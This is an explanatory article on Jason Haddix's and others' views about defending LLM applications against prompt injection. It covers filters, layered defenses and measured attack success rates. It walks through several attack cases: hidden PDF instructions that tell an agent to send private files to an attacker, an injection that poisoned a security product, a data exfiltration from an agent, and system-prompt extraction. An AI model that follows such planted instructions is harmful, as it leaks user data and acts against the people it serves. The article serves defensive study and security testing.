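# Jason Haddix on defending LLM applications and the limits of guardrails

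## The problem to be defended against, and why Haddix expects it to last

Prompt injection is an attack on software that companies build around a large language model (LLM), a model that produces text by predicting what comes next. The attacker supplies text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of the company or the user. The term dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C notes that by the end of 2025 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, ranked prompt injection first among attacks on LLM applications. Vendors sell filters that check the text going into or coming out of the model, and some vendors promise that their filters will stop the attack. Whether anything can stop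 it depends on why models are vulnerable to it.

Jason Haddix attacks such systems for a living. He has spent about 20 years in security, much of it in penetration testing, the authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. OWASP's speaker biography lists the testing firm Redspin, HP, the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, and posts as chief information security officer at the games publisher Ubisoft and at Buddobot. He now runs Arcanum Information Security. He told the podcaster Joe South, in *Hackers Cracked AI Security*, that its business is about half consulting and half training, and that penetration tests of AI systems had been its biggest consulting service for a year. The episode is undated, but mentions of a hectic December and GPT 5.2 place the recording around the turn of 2025–26.

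So he has a commercial interest in the problem lasting, because companies will keep paying people to test for an attack that no product can rule out. Security vendors also sponsor his newsletter, *Executive Offense*, and he is field security chief at one of them, Flare. None of this makes him wrong, but it is a reason to compare his argument with the views of people who have nothing to sell.

### A support assistant and the ways to attack it

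A company might use an AI assistant for customer support that reads tickets, answers customers and can query customer records. Ordinary software around the model assembles the text that the model will continue. The text starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company gives the model before any user writes to it, such as to discuss only the company's products and never show one customer's details to another. The customer's message comes next. The model's continuation may be a reply or a request to use a tool, which is a function the model can call. In this case, the tool is a database query. The software runs the query, adds the result to the end of the text and passes the longer text back to the model. The assistant is an agent because the model chooses actions and carries them out through tools.

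In a direct prompt injection, the user writes the attack. For example, a customer might send a message designed to override the system prompt and retrieve other people's orders. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will later read, such as a document attached to a ticket, and never needs to message the assistant. The model reads the instructions when an employee makes an ordinary request, such as asking for a summary of the day's tickets. Any query the hidden text triggers runs with whatever access the company gave the assistant.

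Haddix told South about a real case in which a security company had built a product that used an LLM to add background to security alerts. The model could search the internet for information on attackers. Haddix's team used prompt injection to make the agent fetch the testers' own data, which poisoned the system. The client had not planned for that, and Haddix said the attack was not complicated.

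A jailbreak, by contrast, targets the model's own safety rules. Someone who talks the support assistant into explaining how to make a drug has jailbroken it, even though no customer record has leaked. Haddix does not sharply distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection. Arcanum's public catalogue of attacks treats jailbreaking as one of many "intents" that a person injecting a prompt might have, alongside listing the model's tools or attacking other users. His remarks about jailbreaks are therefore usually about prompt injection too.

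### Haddix's argument

Haddix's starting point is that developers build models to answer questions by predicting the next piece of text, so he does not blame the models for being easy to trick. Such an attack needs no malfunction, because the model continues an attacker's text by the same process it uses for a customer's.

Training can remove particular tricks. One of the earliest jailbreaks wrapped a forbidden request in a sentimental story about a grandmother, and Haddix says it no longer works because developers have trained many such instances out "pretty aggressively". But he says some tricks that worked on the first models still work on models of the GPT 5.2 generation. From this he concludes that "with this architecture" nobody will be able to guarantee with 100% certainty that an exchange between one user and one model is safe.

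That argument is incomplete on its own. It generalises from a few years of patching, and a developer could reply that new tricks may run low, or that models may learn the general rule behind the patches. The premise about answering questions is too simple, since developers also train models to refuse. The argument still needs a reason why the remaining weakness should resist training.

*AI Under Fire*, the 29 January 2026 issue of Haddix's newsletter Executive Offense, discusses Clawdbot, an agent that people install with full access to their own computers. In its example, a user asks Clawdbot to summarise a PDF that contains hidden instructions to send the user's private files to an attacker. Haddix explains that the model does not separate content to analyse from instructions to execute the way humans do. Whether it obeys depends on the model and on how the system prompt is put together.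 He also notes that Clawdbot's documentation recommends a particular model partly for its better resistance to prompt injection, which he takes as a sign that the maintainers know the danger is real.

In this passage, Haddix is partly relaying a thread by Rahul Sood, the founder of the computer maker VoodooPC. He quotes Sood before the passage and lists Sood's recommendations after it. The idea was not new to Haddix, though. According to the episode notes of the AI Security Podcast (2025), he and the security writer Daniel Miessler discussed prompt injection as a "fundamental, unsolved problem" that September.

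### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

This problem looks much like SQL injection, which security engineers have known about for nearly 30 years. Suppose the support desk also has a search form for order numbers. A careless program pastes whatever the visitor types into a command in SQL, the language programs use to work with databases. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a number changes the command, and may be able to read or change the whole database.

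SQL injection has a structural cure, the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill it. The database treats that text only as data, whatever characters it contains. This defence doesn't depend on recognising attacks, so it works against new ones too.

An LLM has no such slot. The system prompt, the customer's ticket and the query results all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), which it processes in the same way. Inside the model, David C writes, there is "only ever 'next token'". A developer can put markers around the ticket and tell the model that everything between them is data. David C cites Microsoft's finding that such marking makes injection harder, but the markers and the instruction to respect them are more tokens in the same sequence. Training a model to rank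 the company's instructions above anything that looks like an instruction in a document has a similar limit. It changes the odds of what comes next, but doesn't give the model a part of the input that it cannot obey.

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. He prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls an LLM "inherently confusable". If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests, it may be a poor use for an LLM. He recalls that SQL injection peaked around 2010, and that a decade of breaches and leaks led to the better defaults that have since made it rare. He fears a similar wave of breaches from LLM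 applications.

This supports Haddix better than his own reasoning about helpful models does. It comes from a government body that doesn't sell tests, and it is based on how the systems process text, whereas Haddix relied only on tricks that worked last year. The argument is still about present designs. David C writes "may", and Haddix's phrase "with this architecture" leaves room for a future model that keeps instructions and data apart.

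### What the claim covers

Haddix's point is about what anyone can guarantee about the model. It does not mean that every system containing a model is unsafe. If the support desk's database returns only the logged-in customer's records, an injected instruction cannot fetch anyone else's, even if it completely fools the model, because the database enforces this limit without relying on the model.

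He does not promise clients safe systems either. When they ask how to defend themselves, he recommends defense in depth, which means using several different protections so that if one fails, the others may still stop an attack. He says that even the full set only gets them to "98 percentile", but he gives no measurement to support that number.

A company that deploys an LLM cannot rule out prompt injection the way a programmer can rule out SQL injection by using parameterised queries throughout, so it has to plan for an attempt to succeed. The lack of a 100% guarantee against prompt injection is therefore a more specific problem than the fact that nobody guarantees any large program to be free of faults.

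### Falling success rates in 2026

Models have become much harder to inject since Haddix spoke to South. At the start of the year, persistent attackers still got past the defences of Claude Opus 4.6 more than half the time, according to VentureBeat, which took the finding from the system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. Two weeks before that model came out, the security firm PromptArmor used an injection to make Anthropic's Cowork agent send private data out through a web address that its sandbox allowed. The attack worked on a small Claude model and on Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

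By June, Anthropic was reporting that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card, reported that adaptive attacks, which change in response to earlier failures, succeeded against Fable 5 on coding tasks 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Progress was uneven, and Mythos 5 scored between two earlier Anthropic models on coding and computer-use safety tests as a whole. But Anthropic also reported robustness gains for Sonnet 5, and a September review, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, noted a further improvement against indirect injection.

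OpenAI measured direct and indirect attacks separately. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August, direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. The attacker was GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find such weaknesses. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% against the related models Terra and Luna. The tests differ, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is in the direction we would expect from the argument about data and instructions. These models are no longer the newest, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November.

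The risk that a 3.77% rate poses to the support desk depends on how often an attacker can try. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 3.77%, the chance is about 50% after 18 attempts and 98% after 100. At 0.05%, it takes about 1,400 attempts to reach 50%. Real attempts are not independent, since a text that fails once will often fail again, and a person who learns from failures does better than the formula predicts. TechRepublic also points out that the published rates are not the probability of a breach in a live system. Still, an attacker can keep sending tickets with almost no effort or expense.

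These numbers do not refute Haddix, and no measured success rate could. Even after ten thousand failed attacks in a row, the true success rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence, and that limit would apply only to the kinds of attack tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the company has "not found evidence" of a critical-severity jailbreak, which is the result of a search and not proof that none exists. Refuting Haddix would take a mechanism that, like the parameterised query, makes the content of the attack irrelevant.

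Another of his remarks, that tricking the models is "really easy", is out of date given the numbers, and his own account of Fable 5 also suggests this. On Black Hills Information Security's *Talkin' Bout [Infosec] News* (2026), recorded on 15 June, he said that a jailbreak for the new model had circulated within days of its release, but that users got about two responses before a classifier cut them off, which was the furthest he had seen anybody get. He uses "classifier" to mean a filter that judges the intent of a conversation and stops it if it falls outside the system's purpose, and this one was separate from the model. He had called such filters weak a few months earlier, but this one stopped the people he was watching even though the jailbreak worked on the model.

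He has not changed his mind about the model itself. *Security in a post-Mythos world*, his 8 May issue of Executive Offense, covers AI that finds software flaws and does not address the question. Executive Offense's *FireSideChats*, from 22 June, refers to "the impossibility of completely preventing model jailbreaking".

Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, took the same position at a London trade conference that month. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Fogel called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem, because models process their input as a single token sequence and nothing reliably enforces privilege boundaries within it. Fogel works for a security vendor, Pillar Security, so he has an interest much like Haddix's. His other point, which does not depend on the architecture, is that an injection that once produced a bad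 answer can now set off a chain of real actions, because companies have given their agents tools. The support assistant of 2026 is harder to fool than its predecessor, but it can do more damage when an attack succeeds.

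## Choosing and placing input and output filters

Filters are the most common protection against prompt injection, according to *Beyond guardrails* (2026), a post by the business software company Red Hat. In his interview with South, Haddix described two kinds. A guardrail works like a traditional firewall. When it detects text that looks like a known type of prompt injection, it drops the connection or stops the user from continuing. A classifier assesses the intent of the conversation and can check either the model's input or its output. Haddix recommends that clients put the guardrail in front of the model and use the classifier to check the output.

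On the support desk, the guardrail would check a customer's message before it reaches the model, and the classifier would check the model's draft reply before it reaches the customer. Ticket attachments and database results also reach the model, so a filter on the chat box would miss an indirect injection hidden in one of them. For an assistant that reads strangers' documents, checking tool results is at least as important as checking the chat, though *Injection Firewalls*, a guide by jinnu92, treats it as optional.

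Vendors often call both kinds guardrails. Red Hat's *AI security defending against prompt injection and unsafe actions* sorts guardrails by position into input, output, and "runtime", which covers rules about tool use. Its input guardrails include a check for disallowed intent, which Haddix would call a classifier. Because the name doesn't show which kind a product is, a buyer has to ask how it works.

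### How filters decide

The simplest filter searches text for a list of patterns, usually written as regular expressions. indepth.dev's *Building Model Armor*, a developer's account of a layered filter, notes that such rules are instant and easy to audit. A compliance team can see which rule blocked a request. But a list only catches what its author thought of. A small model trained on known attacks can also catch paraphrases and new variants, though it gives a score without explaining it.

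In the same account, an LLM judges harder cases, such as telling a security researcher who asks how SQL injection works from an attacker who asks the same thing. If the two messages are identical, the judge can only go by the rest of the conversation. The judge is expensive, so it runs only when the small model is uncertain, which means it never sees an attack that the small model confidently scores as harmless. Haddix's guardrails include both approaches, since some rely partly on regular expressions and others are security LLMs.

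When a filter flags a message, the software can block it, log it, or send it somewhere safer. The choice matters a lot once there are false alarms.

### Why attacks get past them

Haddix told South that the model's input and output filters are "all pretty weak right now". He compared bypassing them to bypassing a web application firewall, which sits in front of a website and inspects each request for signs of known attacks. Testers have long bypassed these firewalls by writing attacks in a form that the firewall does not detect but the website still processes.

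Attackers can evade an LLM's filter more easily than a website's because a website accepts requests in a limited number of formats, while an LLM can understand a huge range of human expression. To block an attack reliably, the filter would have to recognise it in every form the model can understand. The public taxonomy of attacks that Haddix's firm maintains grew from 107 to 172 entries by July 2026, according to Executive Offense's *The Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy 1.6.1*, although the count includes attackers' goals and doesn't measure how often each attack works.

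A company could close the gap by using a filter as capable as the main model, but few would want to pay for it. As Red Hat explains, a filter has to be quick, so it usually runs on a faster, less capable model, and an equally powerful one would make every request slower and more expensive. It would also be another LLM reading the attacker's text, and Red Hat asks why someone who can trick the main model couldn't trick the filter too. A stronger filter should still help, because the same text has to fool both models and the filter has a narrower job, but it wouldn't guarantee protection.

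Red Hat also makes the firewall comparison and draws a more useful lesson from it. Web application firewalls are worth having as a safety net against known attacks on insecure applications that nobody can properly fix, but they don't make those applications secure.

### Judging intent instead of listing phrases

According to the notes for *From Blue Team Challenges to AI Innovations*, an episode of the Simply Defensive podcast, Haddix explains why input validation is "a losing game" for LLM security and then argues for classifiers, guardrails and LLM-based routing. The two positions are compatible, though they may seem contradictory. The notes are the hosts' summary, so the wording may not be his.

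Input validation means checking that input has the expected format before a program uses it. A search box for order numbers can reject everything except digits, and nobody can write an SQL command in digits alone. A support chat has to accept ordinary language, so it can't restrict input this way. It can block a list of forbidden phrases instead, but attackers can keep rephrasing to avoid them.

A classifier can work from the company's description of what the assistant is for, such as orders, deliveries and returns, and stop conversations about anything else, however they are worded. That description can stay short while the list of known attacks grows. The classifier can miss attacks that stay on topic, though. A request for someone else's order is still about orders, so the company should have the database check whose order it is. Guardrails that match patterns have to keep up with the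 growing list of attacks, which is close to a losing game, and they are mainly useful for stopping known attacks with little compute.

In LLM-based routing, a model sorts each message by type, and the software sends it to a component built for that type. A question about delivery times might go to a model with no database access, a question about an order to a model that can look up that customer's orders, and anything else to an employee. An attacker can also try to fool the router, but if it can only choose between these three destinations, the attacker gets no more access than the most powerful one has.

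### What false alarms cost

Suppose the support desk receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks. Its filter detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate messages. It catches 95 attacks and misses 5, but it also blocks 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate messages. Fewer than 1 in 100 blocked messages is an attack, even though both error rates look low, because attacks are so rare. For half of the blocked messages to be attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%.

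Filters that produce a score let the company set the threshold above which a message counts as an attack. These invented figures show what might happen if the support desk moved it:

| Setting | Attacks detected | False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 20 | about 1,000 |
| Original | 95% | 1% | 95 | 5 | 9,999 |
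| Tighter | 99% | 5% | 99 | 1 | 49,995 |

Tightening the filter stops four more attacks but blocks about 40,000 more legitimate messages. Loosening it lets through about 9,000 more legitimate messages and 15 more attacks. The right setting depends on what a missed attack can do. If the database returns only the customer's own records, a missed attack may do very little harm, and the looser setting is probably better.

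False alarms also tend to hit the same people, so a filter with an average false-alarm rate of 1% can still be useless to a small group of legitimate users. On *Talkin' Bout [Infosec] News*, Corey Ham said he couldn't get a single query through Anthropic's Fable model. When he typed something like "Apple", the system moved him to the Opus model. Ham blamed the model's memory of him as a penetration tester. Haddix, also on the show, said his team had the same trouble for most of a week.

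At least Ham still got an answer from another model. The support desk could similarly pass flagged messages to a version of the assistant that cannot query the database. Passing them to employees would be safer for customers but expensive. At two minutes each, the 10,094 flagged messages in the original example would take about 336 hours to read.

Ewerlof, a blogger on software reliability, recommends running a new filter in the background at first. The filter logs what it would have blocked but lets every message through to the model, and the company reduces false alarms before turning on blocking. The filter gives no protection during this trial. Ewerlof also warns that checking output is the most expensive part. It also slows the service for customers if they have to wait for the filter to approve a whole reply.

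### Schulhoff's case against buying them

Sander Schulhoff, who ran an early prompt-injection competition called HackAPrompt, thinks companies should not buy guardrails at all. The notes for his December 2025 episode of Lenny's Podcast, *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*, say that the guardrails companies buy "don't actually work". He means LLM-based filters on input and output, so his criticism covers both of Haddix's kinds of filter. Like Haddix, Schulhoff sells courses and attack testing.

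A few thousand test prompts can estimate a filter's detection rate well if real attacks resemble the test prompts, just as a pollster does not need a bigger sample for a bigger country. This weakens one of Haddix's arguments against vendors' claims to catch 99% of attacks. He puts the number of possible prompts for a model like GPT-5 at a 1 followed by a million zeros, and concludes that these vendors have tested almost none of them.

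In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff writes that vendors usually test their filters with a fixed set of prompts designed to attack other models. A real attacker sees what the filter blocks and changes the attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues tested defenses against attacks that adapt like this. Schulhoff, a co-author, says in the transcript *Sander Schulhoff 2.0* that human attackers broke all of the defenses in roughly 10 to 30 attempts. The podcast's host added that a researcher got through to ServiceNow's AI agents with the company's prompt-injection protection switched on.

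Schulhoff also says that filters don't deter attackers. In his live challenges, people kept trying until they got through, even when it took a bit longer. But people who enter a contest to break filters are not typical attackers, many of whom would presumably move on to an easier target.

How much a need for 10 to 30 attempts hinders an attacker also depends on how the company responds to them. If the support desk suspends an account after three flagged messages, an attacker who needs ten tries may not get them. But new accounts are often easy to open, and an attacker who can buy the same filter can practise on it in private. The suspension rule would also have locked out Ham, and it does little against indirect injection, where the text may come from someone without an account.

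Even an imperfect filter makes an attacker do more work. At the 3.77% success rate for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, an attacker needs about 18 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success. If a filter stopped 95% of attempts, regardless of whether they would have fooled the model, the attacker would need about 370. The real improvement would be smaller, because attackers adapt to the filter and the strange phrasing that confuses a model may also get past the filter.

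Schulhoff tells companies to restrict what the model can reach. He says that a chatbot without tools or access to other people's data needs no filter, since users could get the same harmful text from a public chatbot. He allows that very specific guardrails may be somewhat useful, such as one that stops an assistant from discussing competitors, but he worries that general ones make companies overconfident.

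Haddix agrees with most of this, but he still tells clients to install filters. *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* (Brauchler, 2025), a set of slides for the Black Hat security conference, takes a similar view. It predicts that attackers will bypass every guardrail, and classes guardrails as "defense-in-depth measures, not first-order security controls". Using filters as a secondary defense seems the better conclusion from the evidence. A filter that is 95% effective doesn't justify giving an assistant access to every customer's records, but it helps somewhat once the company has restricted that access.

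### What the developers of filters say

At the RSA security conference in 2026, Jamison Utter of A10 Networks presented a filter that uses a small language model, trained on attack data, to check prompts and responses in real time. Security Boulevard's *RSAC 2026 no easy fixes for expanding AI attack surface* (2026) reports that Utter said most guardrail products failed under production load and that A10 had built this one to survive it. That claim is about capacity and doesn't include a detection rate or false-alarm rate. Red Hat also expects the gap in understanding to be in small models like this one.

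Other sellers are more critical of the market. Pelaseyed (2026), a co-founder of Superagent, calls most guardrails "security theater". He thinks it is reasonable to constrain what an agent does, but says that most products are generic and static, and have little to do with the agent they are supposed to protect. According to Blue41's *2025 lessons learned from OWASP*, an injection that works on a sales assistant looks completely different from one that works on an agent handling insurance claims, so a filter tuned for one is of limited use for the other. *Reflections on RSAC 2026*, from the security vendor HiddenLayer, calls filtering important but warns against treating it as the whole answer. Both Pelaseyed and HiddenLayer gain if buyers distrust standard filters, but Schulhoff's exception for very specific guardrails also suggests that generic ones are limited.

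The best evidence in favour of filters comes from Haddix, who saw the classifier on Fable 5 stop people whose jailbreak had worked on the model. This is an observation, not a measurement, and a leading AI developer built the filter for its own model. The filter also had limits, since Amazon researchers found a jailbreak after Fable had been public for four days, according to Executive Offense.

Haddix seems to think companies neglect some other parts of AI security more than filters. In Executive Offense's *CISO Tea Time* (April 2026), he complains that companies pay for AI licences but leave out the security controls. The controls he names include a list of the agents in use, a clean-up of who can read which documents, and tests for prompt injection. None of them is a filter against prompt injection. This is weak evidence of what he would tell the support desk to buy first, because the passage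 is mainly about AI tools for employees and his own firm sells the tests.

A company that buys a filter can ask for the detection and false-alarm rates that A10's announcement lacked. The detection rate should come from testers who could see what the filter blocked and try again, and the false-alarm rate from running the filter on the company's own messages. The tests should also cover every language the company's customers write in, because Schulhoff says people in the industry have told him that some products barely work outside English.

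## Adding layers around the model and the web application

Haddix told South that he recommends defense in depth to clients, using seven measures: a guardrail in front of the model, a classifier on its output, conventional web security based on regular expressions, output encoding, a safety-tuned model, security directives in the system prompt, and per-user access control for the databases and agents.

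A few months earlier he had presented a simpler scheme in a video with the YouTuber NetworkChuck. Executive Offense's *Post Hacker Summer Camp Issue Pt 1* describes its three layers as the web, the AI model, and the data and tools the model uses. Two written summaries of the video, Video Highlight's *Hacking AI is TOO EASY (this should be illegal)* and Coconote's *AI Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), agree on what goes in each layer. The web layer holds input and output validation and other basic IT security. The model layer holds a "firewall" for AI, made of guardrails and classifiers. In the data and tools layer, API keys (the credentials one program uses to call another) give only the access a task needs. Neither summary mentions a safety-tuned model or security directives, which fit best in the model layer because they act on the model.

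Applied to the support assistant, the seven measures look like this:

| Layer | Measure | What it can stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Pattern-based web security | A known attack typed into a login or search form | Attacks in ordinary language, and mistakes in the application's own logic |
| Web | Output encoding | A reply that runs as code in someone's browser | Private or false information in plain words |
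| Model | Inbound guardrail | A message that resembles a known injection | New wording, and text that arrives in an attachment |
| Model | Outbound classifier | A reply that has nothing to do with orders | A leak that looks like a normal answer, and any action taken before the reply |
| Model | Safety-tuned model | Many injections that the filters miss | The share that still works |
| Model | Security directives | Careless disclosure and clumsy attacks | An attacker who gets the model to ignore them |
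| Data and tools | Access control by user | A query for another customer's order | Misuse of the customer's own access, such as cancelling their order |

A classifier that checks only an agent's final reply can run too late to prevent harm. For example, if an injected instruction makes the assistant issue a refund and then write a polite reply, the classifier checks the reply only after the refund has gone through.

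### Output encoding and ordinary web security

Web pages are written in HTML, which uses tags in angle brackets to control how the browser displays text. Suppose a customer asks the assistant how to make a word bold on a web page, and the model answers `<b>sale</b>`. If the chat page inserts that answer unchanged, the browser applies the tags, and the customer sees "sale" in bold instead of the tags they asked about. Output encoding prevents this by replacing each angle bracket with a code, such as `&lt;` for the opening one, which the browser displays as a bracket without treating it as part of a tag.

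A browser that renders harmless tags in the model's reply, such as those for bold text, may also run a script in that reply, which security engineers call cross-site scripting. The script runs as part of the company's page, so it can often do whatever the reader can do there. An attacker who can inject a prompt may be able to make the model write such a script. Like a parameterised query for a database, output encoding works without recognising the attack, so clever wording doesn't get around it.

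Encoding has to suit the place where the text appears, since text inside a link needs different treatment from text in a paragraph. Chat windows also tend to display some formatting, links and images, so developers can't encode everything. According to Coconote, attackers can use links and image requests to carry data out. If the chat window loads images from any address the model writes, the request for an image can contain a customer's details. The company can prevent this by loading images only from its own servers.

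Developers also have to encode the text everywhere it appears, including screens that customers never see. In AI Cyber Magazine's *Fall Edition*, Haddix describes companies whose logging tools had no protection against scripts. His team sent code through the chatbot into those tools and could then attack the employees who used them. Another of his clients had copied a common open-source chat interface and never updated it, which left several known flaws in place. According to the notes to a different episode of South's podcast, Security Unfiltered, jailbreaks are here to stay, so output validation and sandboxing (running software where it can do little damage) must provide most of the protection.

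Haddix calls input validation a losing game for conversations, but it still works on what the model passes to other software. If an order number has eight digits, the application can reject anything else the model supplies. One case in the NetworkChuck video is a sales assistant in Slack that pulled in customer data. According to Video Highlight, nothing validated its API calls, and its permissions were too broad.

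### The chat feature that sent everyone's conversations to everyone

Haddix's best example of an ordinary web flaw in an AI product came from a client that had built a chat feature for many users. The application streamed the chat logs over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that a server can keep sending data to a browser, and it sent every user's conversation to every browser. Anyone who opened their browser's built-in developer tools could watch other people's chats arrive, without using prompt injection.

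Each customer asked a normal question and got a normal answer, but the application then sent both to the wrong people. No prompt filter, safer model or output encoding could have prevented this. The seven-item list covers the flaw only if we read "access control for databases and agents" broadly enough to include a stream of logs. The three-layer scheme covers it better because its web layer includes basic security at every interface. The server should check who is connected and send only that person's conversation. A tester can find the mistake in minutes by logging in with two accounts and looking at what each browser receives.

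Other testers find similar flaws. Brandel, in *How we hacked YC Spring 2025 batch's AI agents*, lists three common issues in agents built by startups from the accelerator Y Combinator: getting at another user's data, running arbitrary code, and making a server send requests it shouldn't. The last two long predate LLMs. Brandel's firm sells such tests, as Haddix's does, but anyone with two accounts can check whether one user can get at another's data.

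### What the model's own instructions add

Safety tuning can mean training a model to refuse dangerous requests or to resist injected instructions, and a buyer should ask which of these the developer has measured. The support desk can learn little from general refusal scores, because a request for someone else's order isn't about a dangerous subject.

Security directives are the easiest item on the list to add, since they are just sentences in the system prompt. Haddix told AI Cyber Magazine about a customer that had written many of them, including orders never to reveal the system prompt and never to let the user control the agent. He said one old way of overriding such directives works less often now, but his team had found a newer one that sometimes succeeds on certain models. His testers usually start by trying to extract the system prompt, because it helps them plan attacks on the agents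 behind the first model. The support desk should therefore write its system prompt assuming that customers will read it, and keep passwords and API keys out of it.

### What "98 percentile" could mean

Haddix's "98 percentile" is only an impression. He probably meant that about 2% of attacks would still work, since he had just been explaining that nobody can guarantee safety. Read literally, a percentile would rank a company against others, not measure how many attacks succeed.

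If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. It would pass 50% at the 35th attempt.

As with the published success rates, real attempts aren't independent, so a calculation that assumes they are can come out too high or too low. Suppose the 2% is an average across companies. The attacker can never get into half of them, and 4% of attempts work against the rest. After 50 attempts on each company, the attacker has got into about 87% of the vulnerable ones and none of the others, which is 44% overall.

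Learning from failed attempts, by contrast, raises the attacker's chance of success. If each failure raised the next attempt's chance by a tenth of a percentage point, 50 attempts starting from 2% would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. Haddix's own tests are closer to this case, since his team uses what one attack reveals to build the next. For a determined human attacker, the 64% figure may well be too low.

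The layers aren't independent of each other either. For an attack that has to pass both a guardrail and a classifier, the chance that both miss it is

P(both miss) = P(guardrail misses) × P(classifier misses, given that the guardrail missed).

Suppose the guardrail and the classifier each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes were unrelated, 1% of attacks would pass both. But if the classifier misses 60% of the attacks that the guardrail missed, 6% get through. Some overlap is likely, because when one small model can't decode disguised text, another may fail for the same reason. Haddix's taxonomy has a category, "evasions", for ways past guardrails and classifiers.

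A company therefore gains more from adding a different kind of layer, such as the database's check on whose order it is returning, than from adding a second filter of the same kind. Most of the seven measures address different harms, so the support desk would need a separate estimate for each harm and couldn't multiply the measures together to get an overall figure. For example, output encoding won't keep another customer's address out of a reply, and access control won't stop a script in the employee's dashboard.

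### Cost, and where a small team could start

Haddix says clients' eyes get "super big" when they hear the list, because they hadn't expected it to be so complicated. He also told AI Cyber Magazine that a company can put guardrails and classifiers at every hop, meaning each point where one model or agent passes text to another, but that this adds "a little bit more latency". Most companies only filter at the front end. If a support request passed through three models and each check took a fifth of a second, filtering before and after every model would add 1.2 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for the front end alone. According to Coconote, securing each agent separately also makes a system harder to manage.

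Staff may cost more. Haddix told South that companies building their own specialised assistants need an AI engineer, but that many don't want to pay for one. Some of his clients do have whole development teams who know the technology, usually because they sell a product with AI features. In the April 2026 issue of his newsletter, Executive Offense, he tells security chiefs to fund AI security as a separate budget item with its own staff.

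A team of two or three people can't do everything at once, and the list has no order of priority. Haddix hinted at one when AI Cyber Magazine asked him for the biggest security challenge facing a company that deploys an LLM application. He first said that agents must have only the access they need, then described filtering input and output as the minimum. Access control is the right place to start because it limits the damage whichever attack on the model succeeds.

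The web layer should probably come next, ahead of the filters. Most modern web frameworks encode output by default, so much of the work is finding where a developer has turned that off. The two-account test, software updates, choosing a more resistant model and writing a few directives are also quick. Filters need tuning and someone to handle false alarms, so they are a poor first project for a small team. A company whose assistant already has broad access might still want one as a stopgap while it fixes the permissions.

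The team can then test all the layers together. Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT* describes a tool that quickly runs a broad set of attacks, including attacks spread over several messages, so testers can concentrate on the weak spots it finds. A person can edit the attacks and make the final decision on whether each one succeeded.

### Noticing that a layer has failed

A guardrail that misses an injection passes the message on without an error, as it would a harmless one, so the team usually learns of the mistake only if a later layer catches the attack. For example, the database might refuse a request for customer B's order while customer A is logged in. There may be a bug, or someone may have fooled the model, and either deserves an alert even though no data leaked. To trace what happened, the team needs logs that connect the message, the filters' decisions, the tool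 calls and the database's response.

An attack that gets past every layer leaves no refusal in the logs, only indirect signs such as an unusual number of lookups or a customer complaint. The company can also plant a fake customer record that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, and raise an alarm when the assistant retrieves it.

Many companies would have to start from very little. Derek Banks, who has worked in information security for many years, said on the podcast AI Security Ops that companies don't normally log their application and web traffic properly.

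Privacy law complicates logging, because customers type addresses, complaints and sometimes medical details into a support chat. The notes to the September 2025 episode of the AI Security Podcast include a question about how anyone can detect or investigate a malicious prompt where privacy regulations prevent logging. It's unclear from the notes whether Haddix or the other guest, Daniel Miessler, raised the problem. Not all privacy laws rule out logging, however. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, network security is a legitimate reason to process personal data, as long as the processing is necessary and proportionate.

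A company can often compromise by recording events without the text. For most conversations, it would keep only the filter's score, the tool the model called and whether the database rejected the request. It would keep the full text only when something triggered an alert, for a short period, and let few employees read it. The team then couldn't search old conversations for an attack it has only just learned to recognise. But keeping everything is also risky, because chat logs can leak. The client with the WebSocket exposed its logs to every browser.

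## Limiting the data and tools the model can reach

Once an attack gets past the other layers, the harm it does depends on what the assistant can read and do. Least privilege means giving each user, program or agent only the access its task needs. Security engineers applied it to ordinary software for decades before LLMs. In SE Radio's *Max Corbridge on Securing AI Agents* (2026), Corbridge ranks defenses for agents by how much they achieve, with least privilege first, followed by sandboxing, guardrails, and human approval for irreversible actions.

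### Why agents make injection worse

In the January 2026 issue of Executive Offense, Haddix argues that prompt injection gets worse when developers build an agent around a model, because the model then has "actual capabilities" and can run commands, write files and send requests over the network. He takes the point from a conference talk by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on attacking coding agents.

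This is close to Ariel Fogel's point about chains of real actions. In *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), Anthropic's engineers write that training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but that the possible damage keeps growing as models gain abilities and access.

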